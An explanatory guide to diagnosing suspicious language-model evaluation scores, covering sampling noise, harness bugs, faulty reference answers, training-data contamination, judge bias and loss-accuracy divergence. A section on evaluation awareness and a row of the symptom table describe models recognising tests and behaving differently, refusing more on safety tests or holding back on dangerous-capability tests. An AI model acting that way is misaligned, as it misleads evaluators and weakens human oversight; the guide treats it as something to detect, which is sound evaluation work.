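# Diagnosing suspicious AI evaluation results: contamination, judge bias, evaluation awareness and loss that diverges from accuracy

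## How an evaluation score is produced and where it can go wrong

Evaluators test an AI system by giving it many inputs, grading each output by a rule, and combining the grades into a score. Most evaluations of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring them. Each question or task, with its reference answer or test, is called an item. Developers use the scores to see whether a training run worked and which of two models is better. Governments and outside testers use them to estimate what a model could do, including if someone misused it.

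An evaluation score can be calculated correctly and still give a misleading picture of the model. The model may have seen the answers in training, or it may have recognised the test and behaved differently because of it. If another language model grades the answers, it may favour some for reasons unrelated to quality. During training, people sometimes mistake a falling loss, which measures prediction error, for rising ability. To find out which of these problems explains a suspicious score, one has to know how the score was produced.

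### What a score is evidence of

Developers fit a model to a training set and reserve a held-out set only for measuring performance. Lecture notes from MIT show why this is necessary with an extreme case, a rule that memorises the training set and so fits it perfectly, but does badly on new data. A public benchmark is in effect a held-out set that the whole field shares. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a custom in which model builders can do anything they like with the training set and compete for rank on the test set.

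This custom works only while the two sets stay separate. Language models train on enormous scrapes of the web, where public benchmarks are also posted, so evaluators often don't know whether a model has already trained on the test items. Evaluators can also break this separation themselves. They usually adjust prompts and settings before the final run, and if they do this on the items they later report results for, the settings come to fit those items. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends three sets with no overlap: a handful of items for exploring, a larger set for tuning, and a set that nobody looks at until the end.

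Even with clean data, a score is only evidence of how a model will perform on tasks it has not faced. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the particular questions in the benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). People who quote a score nearly always mean generalized accuracy.

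Inferring an ability from a score goes a step further than predicting performance on similar questions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this step with GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The ability of interest is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The items are a sample from a much larger set that someone could have written. How far the score supports a claim about the ability is the benchmark's construct validity. Nobody can measure the ability directly, as they could a person's height, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out. If scores on one mathematics benchmark correlated as strongly with scores in history trivia as with scores on another mathematics benchmark, there would be little reason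 to say that they measure mathematical ability.

### One item from question to score

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, distinguish the benchmark, which specifies what to measure, from the harness, which carries out the measurement. The harness is the software that prompts the model, extracts its answer and scores it. An invented benchmark item might read, "A baker packs 12 rolls in a box, fills 3 boxes and sells 7 rolls. How many rolls are left?", with 29 as the reference answer.

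The harness first builds a prompt by placing the question in a template, often with an instruction about the answer's format and sometimes with a few worked examples. The model receives all of this text, including any wording that reveals that it is a test.

The model then produces its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Generation usually involves some randomness, and the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. For multiple-choice items the harness can skip generation and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the calculation. For an option *a* made of *m* tokens, following a prompt *x*, the harness adds up the log probabilities of the tokens:

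$$\log P(a \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(a_j \mid x, a_1, \ldots, a_{j-1})$$

The option with the highest total log-probability counts as the model's answer. Each extra token adds a log-probability that is zero or negative, so the raw total tends to favour short options. Some harnesses correct for this by dividing the total by the option's length.

Suppose the model generates this answer to the baker question: "Three boxes hold 36 rolls. After selling 7, the baker has 29." The harness has to extract the final answer from this text. A simple rule takes the last number, 29. But models phrase their answers differently, so a rule that works for one model can miss a correct answer from another.

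Grading comes next. If the item has a reference answer, the harness compares the model's 29 with the reference 29 and records a 1. For a programming task, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. A summary or a piece of advice has no single correct answer to compare against and no code to run, so evaluators often use a judge, a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other models. The judge either reads the item and one answer, usually with a written scoring guide, and returns a grade, or reads two answers and picks the better one.

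*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's engineering guide, describes the tradeoffs between code-based graders and model judges. Code-based graders are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they reject valid answers that don't fit the expected pattern. Model judges can handle open-ended answers, but their verdicts vary between runs and need calibration against human graders. Biderman and colleagues describe a deeper problem with grading free text, which requires deciding whether two differently worded sentences mean the same thing. The best automatic tools for deciding that are the same models being evaluated.

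Last, the harness averages the grades, which it can do in more than one way. In an invented example, a model correctly answers 90 of a benchmark's 100 history items and 5 of its 10 law items. Averaging over items gives 95 out of 110, or 86%, while averaging the two subject scores gives 70%. With repeated attempts, a system that succeeds in 75% of attempts at a task has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent tries and a 42% chance of succeeding all three times, so a report has to specify which figure it gives. Because the result is an average, a fault at any step can appear as a small shift in the score, as Zhao and colleagues note, with no error message.

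### Accuracy and cross-entropy loss

Accuracy is the proportion of items that the model gets right. With *N* items, and *c* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i$$

Cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct text. Lower is better:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

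In language model training, *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The example below uses invented numbers. It has three multiple-choice items, each with four single-letter options, and the loss covers only the correct letter.

| Item | Probability of the correct option | Option the model ranks first | Grade | −ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
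| 1 | 0.90 | the correct one | 1 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.30 | a wrong one, at 0.50 | 0 | 1.204 |
| 3 | 0.60 | the correct one | 1 | 0.511 |

Accuracy is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or 66.7%. The loss is (0.105 + 1.204 + 0.511) / 3, or 0.607. A model that always put all its probability on the correct option would have a loss of 0, and one that spread its probability evenly over the four options would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.386. Some papers report perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is 1.83 here.

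Accuracy can be computed from a model's answers alone, but computing loss requires the model's probabilities, which many companies that sell API access don't release. An outside evaluator may therefore have an accuracy score but no loss to compare it with. During training, a developer has the loss at every step but measures accuracy only occasionally.

### Four failures

Contamination occurs when benchmark items, their answers or close variants get into a model's training data. This happens while developers are assembling the data, before the harness runs, and it takes effect when the model produces its output. Contamination usually raises the score, because a model can recall an answer it could not have worked out, although a leaked copy with wrong answers could in principle lower it. The reported accuracy may still be correct for the benchmark items, but it becomes a less reliable guide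 to how the model would perform on unseen ones.

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) defines contamination as inflated performance that does not generalise, whatever the cause. Under this definition, a model that saw the test items but gained nothing from them is not contaminated, although it would be in the ordinary sense. It is safer to use "contamination" for the presence of the test material and "exposure effect" for the resulting change in the score, because evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

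Judge bias is a judge's tendency to grade on something other than quality. It enters at the grading step and affects only benchmarks graded by a judge, so it cannot explain a strange result on one that a program scores by exact match. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers whatever their quality. Self-preference means that a judge rates its own outputs higher than they deserve, and family preference is the same tendency towards the outputs of related models. The error can raise or lower a score, depending on whether the model under test has the relevant trait. For example, a judge with verbosity bias raises a long-winded model's score and lowers a terse one's, though neither model's ability has changed, so even the benchmark accuracy is wrong.

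A model has evaluation awareness if it can tell that it is being evaluated, whether or not it acts on this. The cues usually come with the prompt, and any effect appears in the output. Awareness changes the score only if the model behaves differently because of it. In a safety test that counts refusals of harmful requests, a model that recognises the test might refuse more often than in ordinary use, which raises the score. In a test of dangerous skills, it might hold back, which lowers the score. In both cases, the score accurately reflects behaviour under test but is a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. A model that doesn't mention being evaluated may still be aware of it, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns.

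When loss diverges from accuracy, every step of the evaluation may have worked as intended, and the mistake lies in how people interpret the results. During training, developers plot loss on the training set, loss on a held-out set, and accuracy on one or more benchmarks. These curves often move together, so people may watch one and assume the others are following it. But training loss can keep falling while held-out loss rises. *Understanding Learning Curves*, part of a Hugging Face course, describes this pattern as a symptom of overfitting, where a model learns its training data too closely to do well on anything else. Loss and accuracy can also diverge, because loss responds to any change in the probability of the correct answer, while accuracy responds only to a change in which answer the model gives. Someone who infers ability from a falling loss may therefore overrate the model, and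 someone who sees flat accuracy and concludes that training has stalled may underrate it.

### Why the cause matters

Each failure needs a different fix. To avoid contamination, evaluators need items the model cannot have seen, either private items or post-cutoff items, which were written after the developer collected the training data. To reduce judge bias, they need a better judge or better instructions for it, and a sample of human grades to compare with the judge's. Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with. Evaluators can make the test look more like ordinary use, and if a model remarks that it is being tested, they can report this beside the score. Loss divergence requires no change to the benchmark, but evaluators need to measure the quantity they care about directly instead of inferring it from another curve.

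None of these repairs can replace another. NIST has begun a programme called AITE which, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, scores models on test data they could not have seen in advance. This is a sound way to prevent contamination, but it does not stop a model from noticing that an unfamiliar question still looks like an exam question. If a judge grades the answers, withholding the questions does not make the judge any fairer either.

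Fixing the wrong problem can also leave people worse informed. For example, a team's model might do surprisingly well on a benchmark of short essays. The team suspects contamination, writes two hundred new essay questions and gets the same high score. If the judge favours length and the model writes long answers, the new score contains the same error, but the team now trusts the result more than before.

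## First checks on a suspicious result

Before testing for contamination, judge bias, evaluation awareness or loss divergence, an evaluator should rule out simpler explanations. The result may reflect sampling noise, the harness may be marking correct answers wrong, or the reference answers may be wrong. These problems are common and easy to check for, and they can look very much like the other four.

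### Sampling noise

Because a benchmark's items are only a sample, a different set would have given a slightly different score. The standard error estimates how far scores typically move for this reason. For an accuracy *p* on *n* independent items:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A model that scores 80% on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, or about 3.5 points, so the model's accuracy on the wider population of items plausibly lies between 76.5% and 83.5%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many items.

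The formula underestimates the standard error when items come in related groups. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several questions about it wrong, so the questions provide less independent information than the same number of unrelated questions would. When Miller (2024) accounted for this grouping in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the standard error tripled on DROP and nearly doubled on MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages.

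Randomness in a model's answers also affects its score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of items. People often run a benchmark several times and report the spread of the scores, but this measures only prediction noise, because every run uses the same items. Averaging several answers per item reduces prediction noise but not data noise. In an idealised case that Miller works through, with item difficulty spread evenly, a second answer per item cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature (the setting that controls how random its output is) to get steadier scores, because this changes the behaviour being tested and can even increase the variation between items.

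Two models that took the same test should be compared item by item. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models A and B both answer the same 500 items:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 370 | 30 |
| A wrong | 15 | 85 |

A scores 80% and B scores 77%. If an evaluator treats the scores as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or 2.6 points. The 95% interval for A's lead then runs from −2.1 to 8.1 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

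But most of that uncertainty comes from how hard the items happened to be, and both models faced the same items. The paired method takes the difference on each item, *d*, which is 1 if only A was right, −1 if only B was right and 0 if they did equally well. The standard error of the average difference is:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(d)}{n}}, \qquad \text{Var}(d) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

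The covariance is positive when the two models tend to get the same items wrong, and the more their results agree, the more noise cancels out of the difference between their scores. Here the paired standard error is 1.3 points and the interval runs from 0.4 to 5.6, so the lead is probably real. Pairing supports a firmer conclusion from the same data, but it requires the grade for each item, not just the total.

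Wang shows that on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, two models that score around 50% need to differ by 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant in an unpaired test. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Many published gaps on small benchmarks are smaller than 8 points.

If one run's accuracy stays above another's at every checkpoint of a training curve, the repetition is weaker evidence of a real gap than it looks, because every checkpoint is tested on the same items. If those items happen to suit one run, they will suit it every time. Wang points out that the curve shows prediction noise but none of the data noise.

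Someone who compares enough models on enough benchmarks will also find a surprising result by luck. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, runs every pairwise comparison and makes the threshold for significance stricter as the number of comparisons grows. Without such a correction, an evaluator who tests only the strangest of twenty results will overstate how strange it is.

A narrow confidence interval does not rule out the faults described below. A harness that marks a third of correct answers wrong will do so on every run, so the measured accuracy will be precise but too low.

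### Faults in the harness

The quickest test of a harness is to submit the benchmark's own reference answers as though a model had written them. They should score 100%. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained small models on the test items of MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. When they ran this check, MATH's reference answers scored about 70%.

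The fault was in a widely used program, EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness. Solutions in MATH mark the final answer with a typesetting command that draws a box around it. The harness removed the box and then passed the answer to a parser that needed the box to find the mathematical expression. The parser could read a boxed 9/7 but returned nothing for the same fraction without the box, so the harness marked the answer wrong. The developers fixed this by passing the parser the whole solution, after which the reference solutions scored 100%. Versions before 0.4.8, from August 2025, contain the bug, so MATH scores computed with this parser in those versions may be too low.

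Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient, because models don't write their answers the way the benchmark's creators did. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, describe a problem about the tension in a rope tied around three balls. The model's answer, P/(3√6), equals the reference answer, √6P/18, but the benchmark's grader compares the form of the expressions and gave the model zero. It is therefore worth also submitting a few correct answers in other forms, along with blank and deliberately wrong answers to make sure that they fail.

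The next check is to count the outputs the harness could not parse. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested five safety benchmarks by editing their items and checking whether scores changed when they should, and ended up documenting failures in its own software. In one case, a pattern-matching rule extracted answers from the outputs of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The rule found an answer in only 44% of outputs and the harness counted the rest as wrong, so the model could not have scored above 44%, however many questions it answered correctly. Edits to the format of the questions also changed how often the rule found an answer, so some of the model's apparent sensitivity to format came from the extraction rule.

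Li and colleagues propose a minimum parse rate of 95% for any scorer of this kind. The number of parse failures also gives a rough bound on the error in the score. If a model scores 62% and the harness failed to parse 9% of its outputs (both numbers invented), the accuracy with perfect parsing is between 62% and 71%, assuming that the harness graded the rest correctly. When comparing two models, the evaluator should check the number of failures for each, since the same extraction rule may fail more often on one model's outputs than on the other's.

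Counting unparsed outputs would not have revealed other faults in the same project. Some of the edits never reached the scorer. The team had updated the code that rendered the prompts, but the scorer built its own prompts in a separate file that nobody had changed. At most 2% of the format edits on TruthfulQA and BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, left the rendered prompts unchanged, but all of them left the scorer's prompts unchanged. The models would therefore have appeared perfectly robust to format changes.

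Very good scores can also come from faults in the test setup. Mistral-7B, another small model, got 0.99 on CrowS-Pairs, which pairs a stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped one. The software had marked the stereotyped sentence as the correct choice, so the score indicated strong bias rather than near-perfect fairness. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 1.000 on a version of TruthfulQA whose data file lists the correct options first, which rewards any preference for the first option. After the team switched to a version with one correct option and shuffled the order, the model scored 0.485.

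The team created one of the bugs while fixing another. Their repaired scorer for ToxiGen, a benchmark on hate speech, looked for the two possible answers among the model's 50 most probable next tokens, but usually neither was there. The scorer then treated both as impossible and defaulted to the more common class, so two kinds of edit appeared to have exactly zero effect. The team noticed only when they looked at the probabilities behind individual results. This evidence comes from one project with two small models, so it doesn't show how often such bugs occur elsewhere. It is still a good reason to repeat the reference-answer test and the parsing count after every repair, and to distrust any result of exactly 0 or 1, or a change of exactly zero.

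Finally, someone has to read raw transcripts: the full prompt as the model received it, the full output, the extracted answer and the grade. This reveals problems that summary statistics aren't designed to catch, such as answers cut off at a length limit, refusals counted as errors, or a tool that failed halfway through a task. The sample can be small. A fault that affects one output in ten has a 96% chance of appearing at least once in 30 randomly chosen transcripts. The sample should include items the model passed, since a fault that inflates the score can only appear there.

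### Wrong reference answers

Even a harness that works perfectly can compare the model's answer with a wrong reference answer. The best-studied recent case is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions that developers often cite when they release a model. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check the question, final answer and worked solution of every item. They accepted 668 items (27%) as released, revised 1,143 (46%) and could not settle the remaining 689 (28%).

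This does not mean that 73% of the answers are wrong. Some of the revised items had a fault only in the worked solution, which graders ignore, and some of the unsettled ones may be fine. A closer measure of wrong answers comes from FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools. It found that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions had answers that were incorrect or misleading according to the published literature, as The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer in full.

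Such errors mostly make scores understate a model's ability. Zhai and colleagues ran eight models on the original and the corrected benchmark, and accuracy was an average of 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected version. On the items where they had changed the question or the answer, it was 30 to 40 points higher.

Someone with a suspiciously low score needs to sort the failures by cause, as Ansari and colleagues did. In their study, physicists examined 308 cases from six physics benchmarks in which graders or auditors had at first counted a model's answer as wrong. The physicists blamed the question or its reference answer in 194 cases, the grader in 95 and the model in only 19. They could not count grader errors on two of the benchmarks because they had no item-level grades from the original evaluation.

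OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the corrected physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, but the team made the correction by dropping 86 of the 202 questions, all from a list that the model had failed in an earlier run. Dropping 86 failed questions could by itself lift the score as high as 82%, so the rise is only as trustworthy as the experts' judgement that those questions were faulty. The result on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter physics, is better evidence because the team repaired 29 questions and dropped only one. The same model went from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grading method. Still, a repair that spells out a missing assumption might also make a problem a little easier.

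High error rates also occur outside the hardest questions. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found annotation errors in about 42% of the items it checked from two benchmarks for translating English into formal logic, and correcting them raised accuracy by 11 to 23 points. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) classified 727 of 1,682 multiple-choice programming questions in APTBench (43%) as lacking a single correct answer, though automated reviewers made those judgements. When a program generates the answers, one mistake in the program can make many of them wrong. In a benchmark on tax rules, *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found that the program had omitted an instruction to treat negative amounts as zero. Restoring it changed 27 of 300 reference answers.

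Even a low error rate in a benchmark's items can reorder the top of its leaderboard. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5% of the items in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, are invalid. Among the models compared, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last before the benchmark was revised and second afterwards. When strong models get nearly every valid item right, the invalid items account for much of the remaining difference in their scores. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found a similar problem in benchmarks for turning questions into database queries, where rankings on the original items correlated only weakly with rankings on the corrected ones.

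An evaluator with limited time should start with the items that a strong model got wrong, because bad reference answers are concentrated there. But this sample can't be used to estimate the benchmark's overall error rate. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own corrections, which came from questions that one system had answered confidently and failed. The sample also misses items where the model agreed with a wrong reference answer. Those items matter because a model that repeatedly reproduces wrong answers, especially odd ones that no common misconception would explain, may have seen them in training. A few dozen items drawn at random from the whole benchmark can be used both to estimate the error rate and to look for these matches.

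Truong and colleagues look for faulty items in benchmarks too large to read by comparing results across many models. On a sound item, stronger models should succeed more often than weaker ones. If success on an item correlates negatively with total score, the item may have a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question. Experts who reviewed the flagged items confirmed a fault in up to 84% of them. The method assumes that the whole benchmark measures one ability, so it can also flag a sound item that tests something different from the rest.

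After removing bad items, the evaluator should check whether the results changed only because the sample is smaller. *BenchMarker* (2026) controls for this by removing the same number of items at random and comparing the results. If the ranking shifts just as much, the shift may be due to the smaller sample.

### Matching symptoms to causes

If the result still looks wrong after these checks, its pattern suggests where to look next. The table lists the most plausible causes given how each failure works, but nobody has measured how often each cause produces each symptom.

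| Symptom | Likeliest cause | Other causes that look the same | Cheapest test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model leads by a few points | Sampling noise | A small but real difference; a difference in parse rates | Compare the models item by item and compute the paired interval |
| A strong model scores implausibly low | Harness fault | Wrong reference answers; a model holding back because it recognises the test; real weakness | Score the reference answers, then read 30 failures |
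| A score is exactly 0 or 100%, or does not move at all after an edit | Harness fault | A benchmark that is too easy or too hard; a robust model | Print the exact text that the scorer received |
| High on old items and low on new ones | Contamination | Harder new items; wrong answers among the new items; a small new set | Run a model that predates both sets; if it drops as far, the new items are harder |
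| The winner changes when the answers swap places | Position bias | A judge whose verdicts vary anyway; two answers of nearly equal quality | Repeat the comparison several times in the same order, then swap |
| The longer answer usually wins | Verbosity bias | Longer answers that really are better | Pad an answer without adding information and have the judge compare the two versions |
| The ranking changes with the judge | Self-preference or family preference | A weak judge; different standards; position or verbosity bias; models too close to rank | Have people grade the items on which the judges disagree |
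| Conduct changes when the prompt looks more realistic | Evaluation awareness | A rewrite that changed the task or its difficulty; noise | Rewrite the prompt to the same extent without adding realism, and compare the two changes |
| Training loss falls while held-out accuracy stays flat | Overfitting, if training repeats the same data; otherwise gains too small to change the model's answers | Held-out items unlike the training data; a harness fault; too few items | Plot held-out loss: a rise suggests overfitting, a fall suggests hidden gains |
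| Held-out loss and accuracy both rise | A model that gets more items right but is more confident when wrong | Loss and accuracy measured on different data; contamination of the accuracy benchmark; noise | Compute both on the same items, and average the loss separately for right and wrong answers |

Several of these tests need a control. A judge that changes its verdict after a swap might also have changed it on a second reading in the same order, so the number of reversals after a swap means little until the evaluator knows how many occur without one. The realistic rewrite also needs a control, because any change of wording can alter what a model does. Only a change larger than an ordinary rewrite produces is evidence of evaluation awareness, and only the excess counts.

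The older model in the contamination test is also a control. Suppose a new model falls from 85% on the old items to 70% on the new ones, and an older model, trained before anyone wrote either set, falls from 60% to 46%. The two drops differ by only one point, so the new items are evidently harder. If the older model had stayed at 60%, contamination would be a much better explanation of the new model's drop. The comparison is rough, because an item that is hard for a weak model may be easy for a strong one.

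### The order of tests

When the symptom does not point clearly to one cause, this order avoids the most wasted work:

1. Sampling noise, because the calculation takes minutes with saved grades and may show that there is nothing to explain.
2. The harness, because every later test that compares scores relies on it.
3. The reference answers. Reading items takes expert time, and a broken parser would fill the list of failures with answers that were right all along.
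4. Loss and accuracy, if the suspicion comes from a training run. The developer can usually recompute both from saved checkpoints without training anything new.
5. The judge, if there is one. An evaluator can regrade saved outputs without running the model again, and tests for contamination or awareness on the same benchmark will use the judge's grades.
6. Contamination, which requires altered or new items and fresh runs of the model.
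7. Evaluation awareness, which requires fresh runs too, and prompts that differ in realism and as little else as possible.

Contamination and evaluation awareness can be hard to tell apart. Rewriting a familiar test question to look like an ordinary request removes signs of a test, but it also removes wording the model may have memorised, and either change could lower the score. Testing for contamination first, with new items that still look like test items, separates the two effects. On a safety test that measures conduct and has no answer to memorise, it makes sense to test for awareness sooner.

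After finding one fault, the evaluator should fix it, rescore the saved outputs, and keep looking if any of the strange result remains. Results on CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics problems, show why the effect of each change should be measured separately. The testing company Artificial Analysis had reported 32.3% for GPT-5.6-Sol on 70 problems. Ansari and colleagues ran the model on 56 of these with the questions unchanged and graded the outputs against solutions they had derived independently. The model scored 82.6%. After they repaired the questions and dropped two more problems, the score rose to 87.5%. Leaving out 14 problems could not have raised the original score above about 40%, so most of the gap must come from differences in how the two groups ran the model and graded it. If the team had reported only the 32.3% and 87.5% scores, readers might have attributed the gap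 to badly written questions.

Each extra test also adds a chance of a false alarm. With ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% when nothing is wrong. Li and colleagues recommend keeping a log of every fault, with the symptom as it first appeared, the fix, and the headline number before and after. If the log also lists the tests that found nothing, a later reader can judge whether one positive result is more than chance would produce across that many tests.

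## Testing for contamination with altered and new items

If a score still looks too high after the harness and reference answers have passed their checks, the model may have seen the benchmark's items in training. Evaluators can test for this by altering the items, or writing new ones, and measuring how far the score falls. This comparison is easy to run but hard to interpret, because new wording can lower the score by making questions harder, and a model that has seen one version of a question may also do better on other versions, which would make the drop smaller.

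### How test items reach training data

Contamination happens most simply when people copy a public benchmark's questions and answers into papers, tutorials and forum threads that developers later collect for training. Benchmarks built from real software bugs have a further problem, because the public code repositories that supply the bugs also contain the fixes. *BenchChecker* (2026) reports that allowing for contamination lowered the success rates of the ten leading systems on two such benchmarks, by up to 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified and up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench. These are relative drops, so an 11.8% drop would take a score of 70% to about 62%.

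Test items can also enter the training data through the smaller sets of questions and answers that developers use for fine-tuning. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model. At least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in the data for one fine-tuning stage. The Olmo team had been reporting ZebraLogic scores and has since fixed the error.

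Most developers try to filter out test items by deleting training text that shares long strings of characters or words with them. This misses what Spiesberger and colleagues call semantic duplicates, which are training examples that look different from a test item but contain the same task or one that includes it. For instance, one exercise in MBPP, a set of short programming problems, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the Olmo 3 training data contains a differently written function that does the same thing. The researchers searched all of the Olmo 3 fine-tuning data and 1% of the pretraining data, and found semantic duplicates of every MBPP item and of 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. No single published filtering method they tested removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

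A language model classified pairs as duplicates or non-duplicates. In a check against human labels, it missed many real duplicates and wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. That rate could produce several false matches per item when the model compares each item with a hundred or more candidates, though a stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs.

Text written by language models can also bring test material into training data. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists several kinds of material that can remain after developers remove exact copies of test questions, including paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions of the questions, and training examples generated by other models.

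Translation can also hide test items. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four small open models on Arabic translations of items from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and then tested them in English. All four scores rose as the amount of Arabic material increased. Mistral-7B went from 57.7% to 69.0%, and Qwen3-1.7B from 55.3% to 58.1%. The study did not train comparison models on the same number of Arabic questions from outside the test, so some of the gain may come from practice with the format.

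### Exposure and its effect on the score

The distinction between contamination and the exposure effect matters in practice. In an experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, described below, models trained on up to ten copies of a test scored about as badly as models not trained on it. In the translation experiment, scores rose, but two probes for exposure to the English items detected little or none.

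Verbatim-recall tests look for evidence of exposure by checking whether a model can reproduce an item. Evaluators use altered and new items to estimate the exposure effect. For this they need the clean score, which the model would have had without seeing the material. They can observe this score only if the developer also trained an otherwise identical model without the test items. Otherwise, they have to estimate it from questions the model has not seen.

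### Comparing the original items with other versions

Three comparisons are useful, and each removes something different that the model might have memorised. The examples below adapt the invented baker item from the first section, with the correct answer in brackets.

| Comparison | Example | What a drop suggests | What the comparison can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased items | "Each box holds 12 rolls. A baker fills 3 boxes, then sells 7 rolls. How many remain?" (29) | The model relied on the original wording | A memorised answer that the new wording still brings up |
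| Changed numbers | 15 rolls in a box, 4 boxes, 11 sold (49) | The model relied on a memorised answer | A memorised method for this particular problem |
| Post-cutoff items of the same kind and difficulty | "Ana is twice as old as Ben, and their ages add up to 27. How old is Ben?" (9) | The model gained on the items it saw, but not on others | A gain that extends to every item of this type |

A sound comparison takes four steps:

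1. Draw a random sample of the original items, and write a rephrased and a renumbered version of each. For the new items, follow the original benchmark's writing process as closely as possible.
2. Have someone who has not seen the originals solve the altered and new items. This catches wrong answers and questions that have accidentally become harder.
3. Run the model under test on every version with the same harness, answer format and temperature. Run several other models too, as a control for difficulty.
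4. Compare the drop in the model's score with the drops in the other models' scores.

An evaluator can pair each rephrased or renumbered item with its original and use the paired standard error. New items have no originals, so the comparison is much noisier. If a model scores 80% on 500 old items and 75% on 500 new ones, the 95% interval for the drop runs from about −0.2 to 10.2 points. New items are also expensive. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* that the 448 expert-written questions in GPQA cost more than $120,000, or about $270 each.

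Rewording can change a model's answers even without contamination. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models carefully checked paraphrases of questions from four benchmarks. Average accuracy typically moved by no more than 5 points, but on GSM8K all 13 models lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points. GSM8K has been public for years and the study did not test for contamination, so part of that loss may have occurred because the models saw the original questions in training. Still, a drop of five points on rephrased mathematics problems is ordinary and not evidence that one model is more contaminated than the rest.

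The size of a drop also means little without an estimate of the clean score. Suppose a hypothetical contaminated model scores 85% on the original items and 75% on altered ones. The alteration has removed the whole exposure effect if the model's clean score is 75%, but only a third of it if the clean score is 55%.

Sun and colleagues tested how well 20 ways of altering benchmark items remove the exposure effect. They took ten models that had passed three contamination checks and fine-tuned them on five benchmarks. The alterations included synonyms, translation, reordered answer options and new questions modelled on the old ones, and each was assessed for fidelity and resistance. An alteration has high fidelity if a clean model gets the same items right before and after it, and high resistance if training on the original items does not change which altered items the model gets right. None of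 the 20 methods had significantly higher resistance than leaving the items unchanged on all five benchmarks, so a drop on altered items is likely to understate the exposure effect.

### Using reference models to control for difficulty

The previous section used one older model to check whether new items were harder than old ones. In 2024, Dekoninck and colleagues developed this idea into a statistical test, ConStat, which uses about 20 reference models. All of them answer the original benchmark *D* and a comparison benchmark *R*, made up of rephrased or new items. The test then finds the score on *D* that corresponds to the same rank among the reference models as the target model's score on *R*:

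$$\text{expected score} = F_D^{-1}\big(F_R(s_R)\big), \qquad \text{estimated effect} = s_D - \text{expected score}$$

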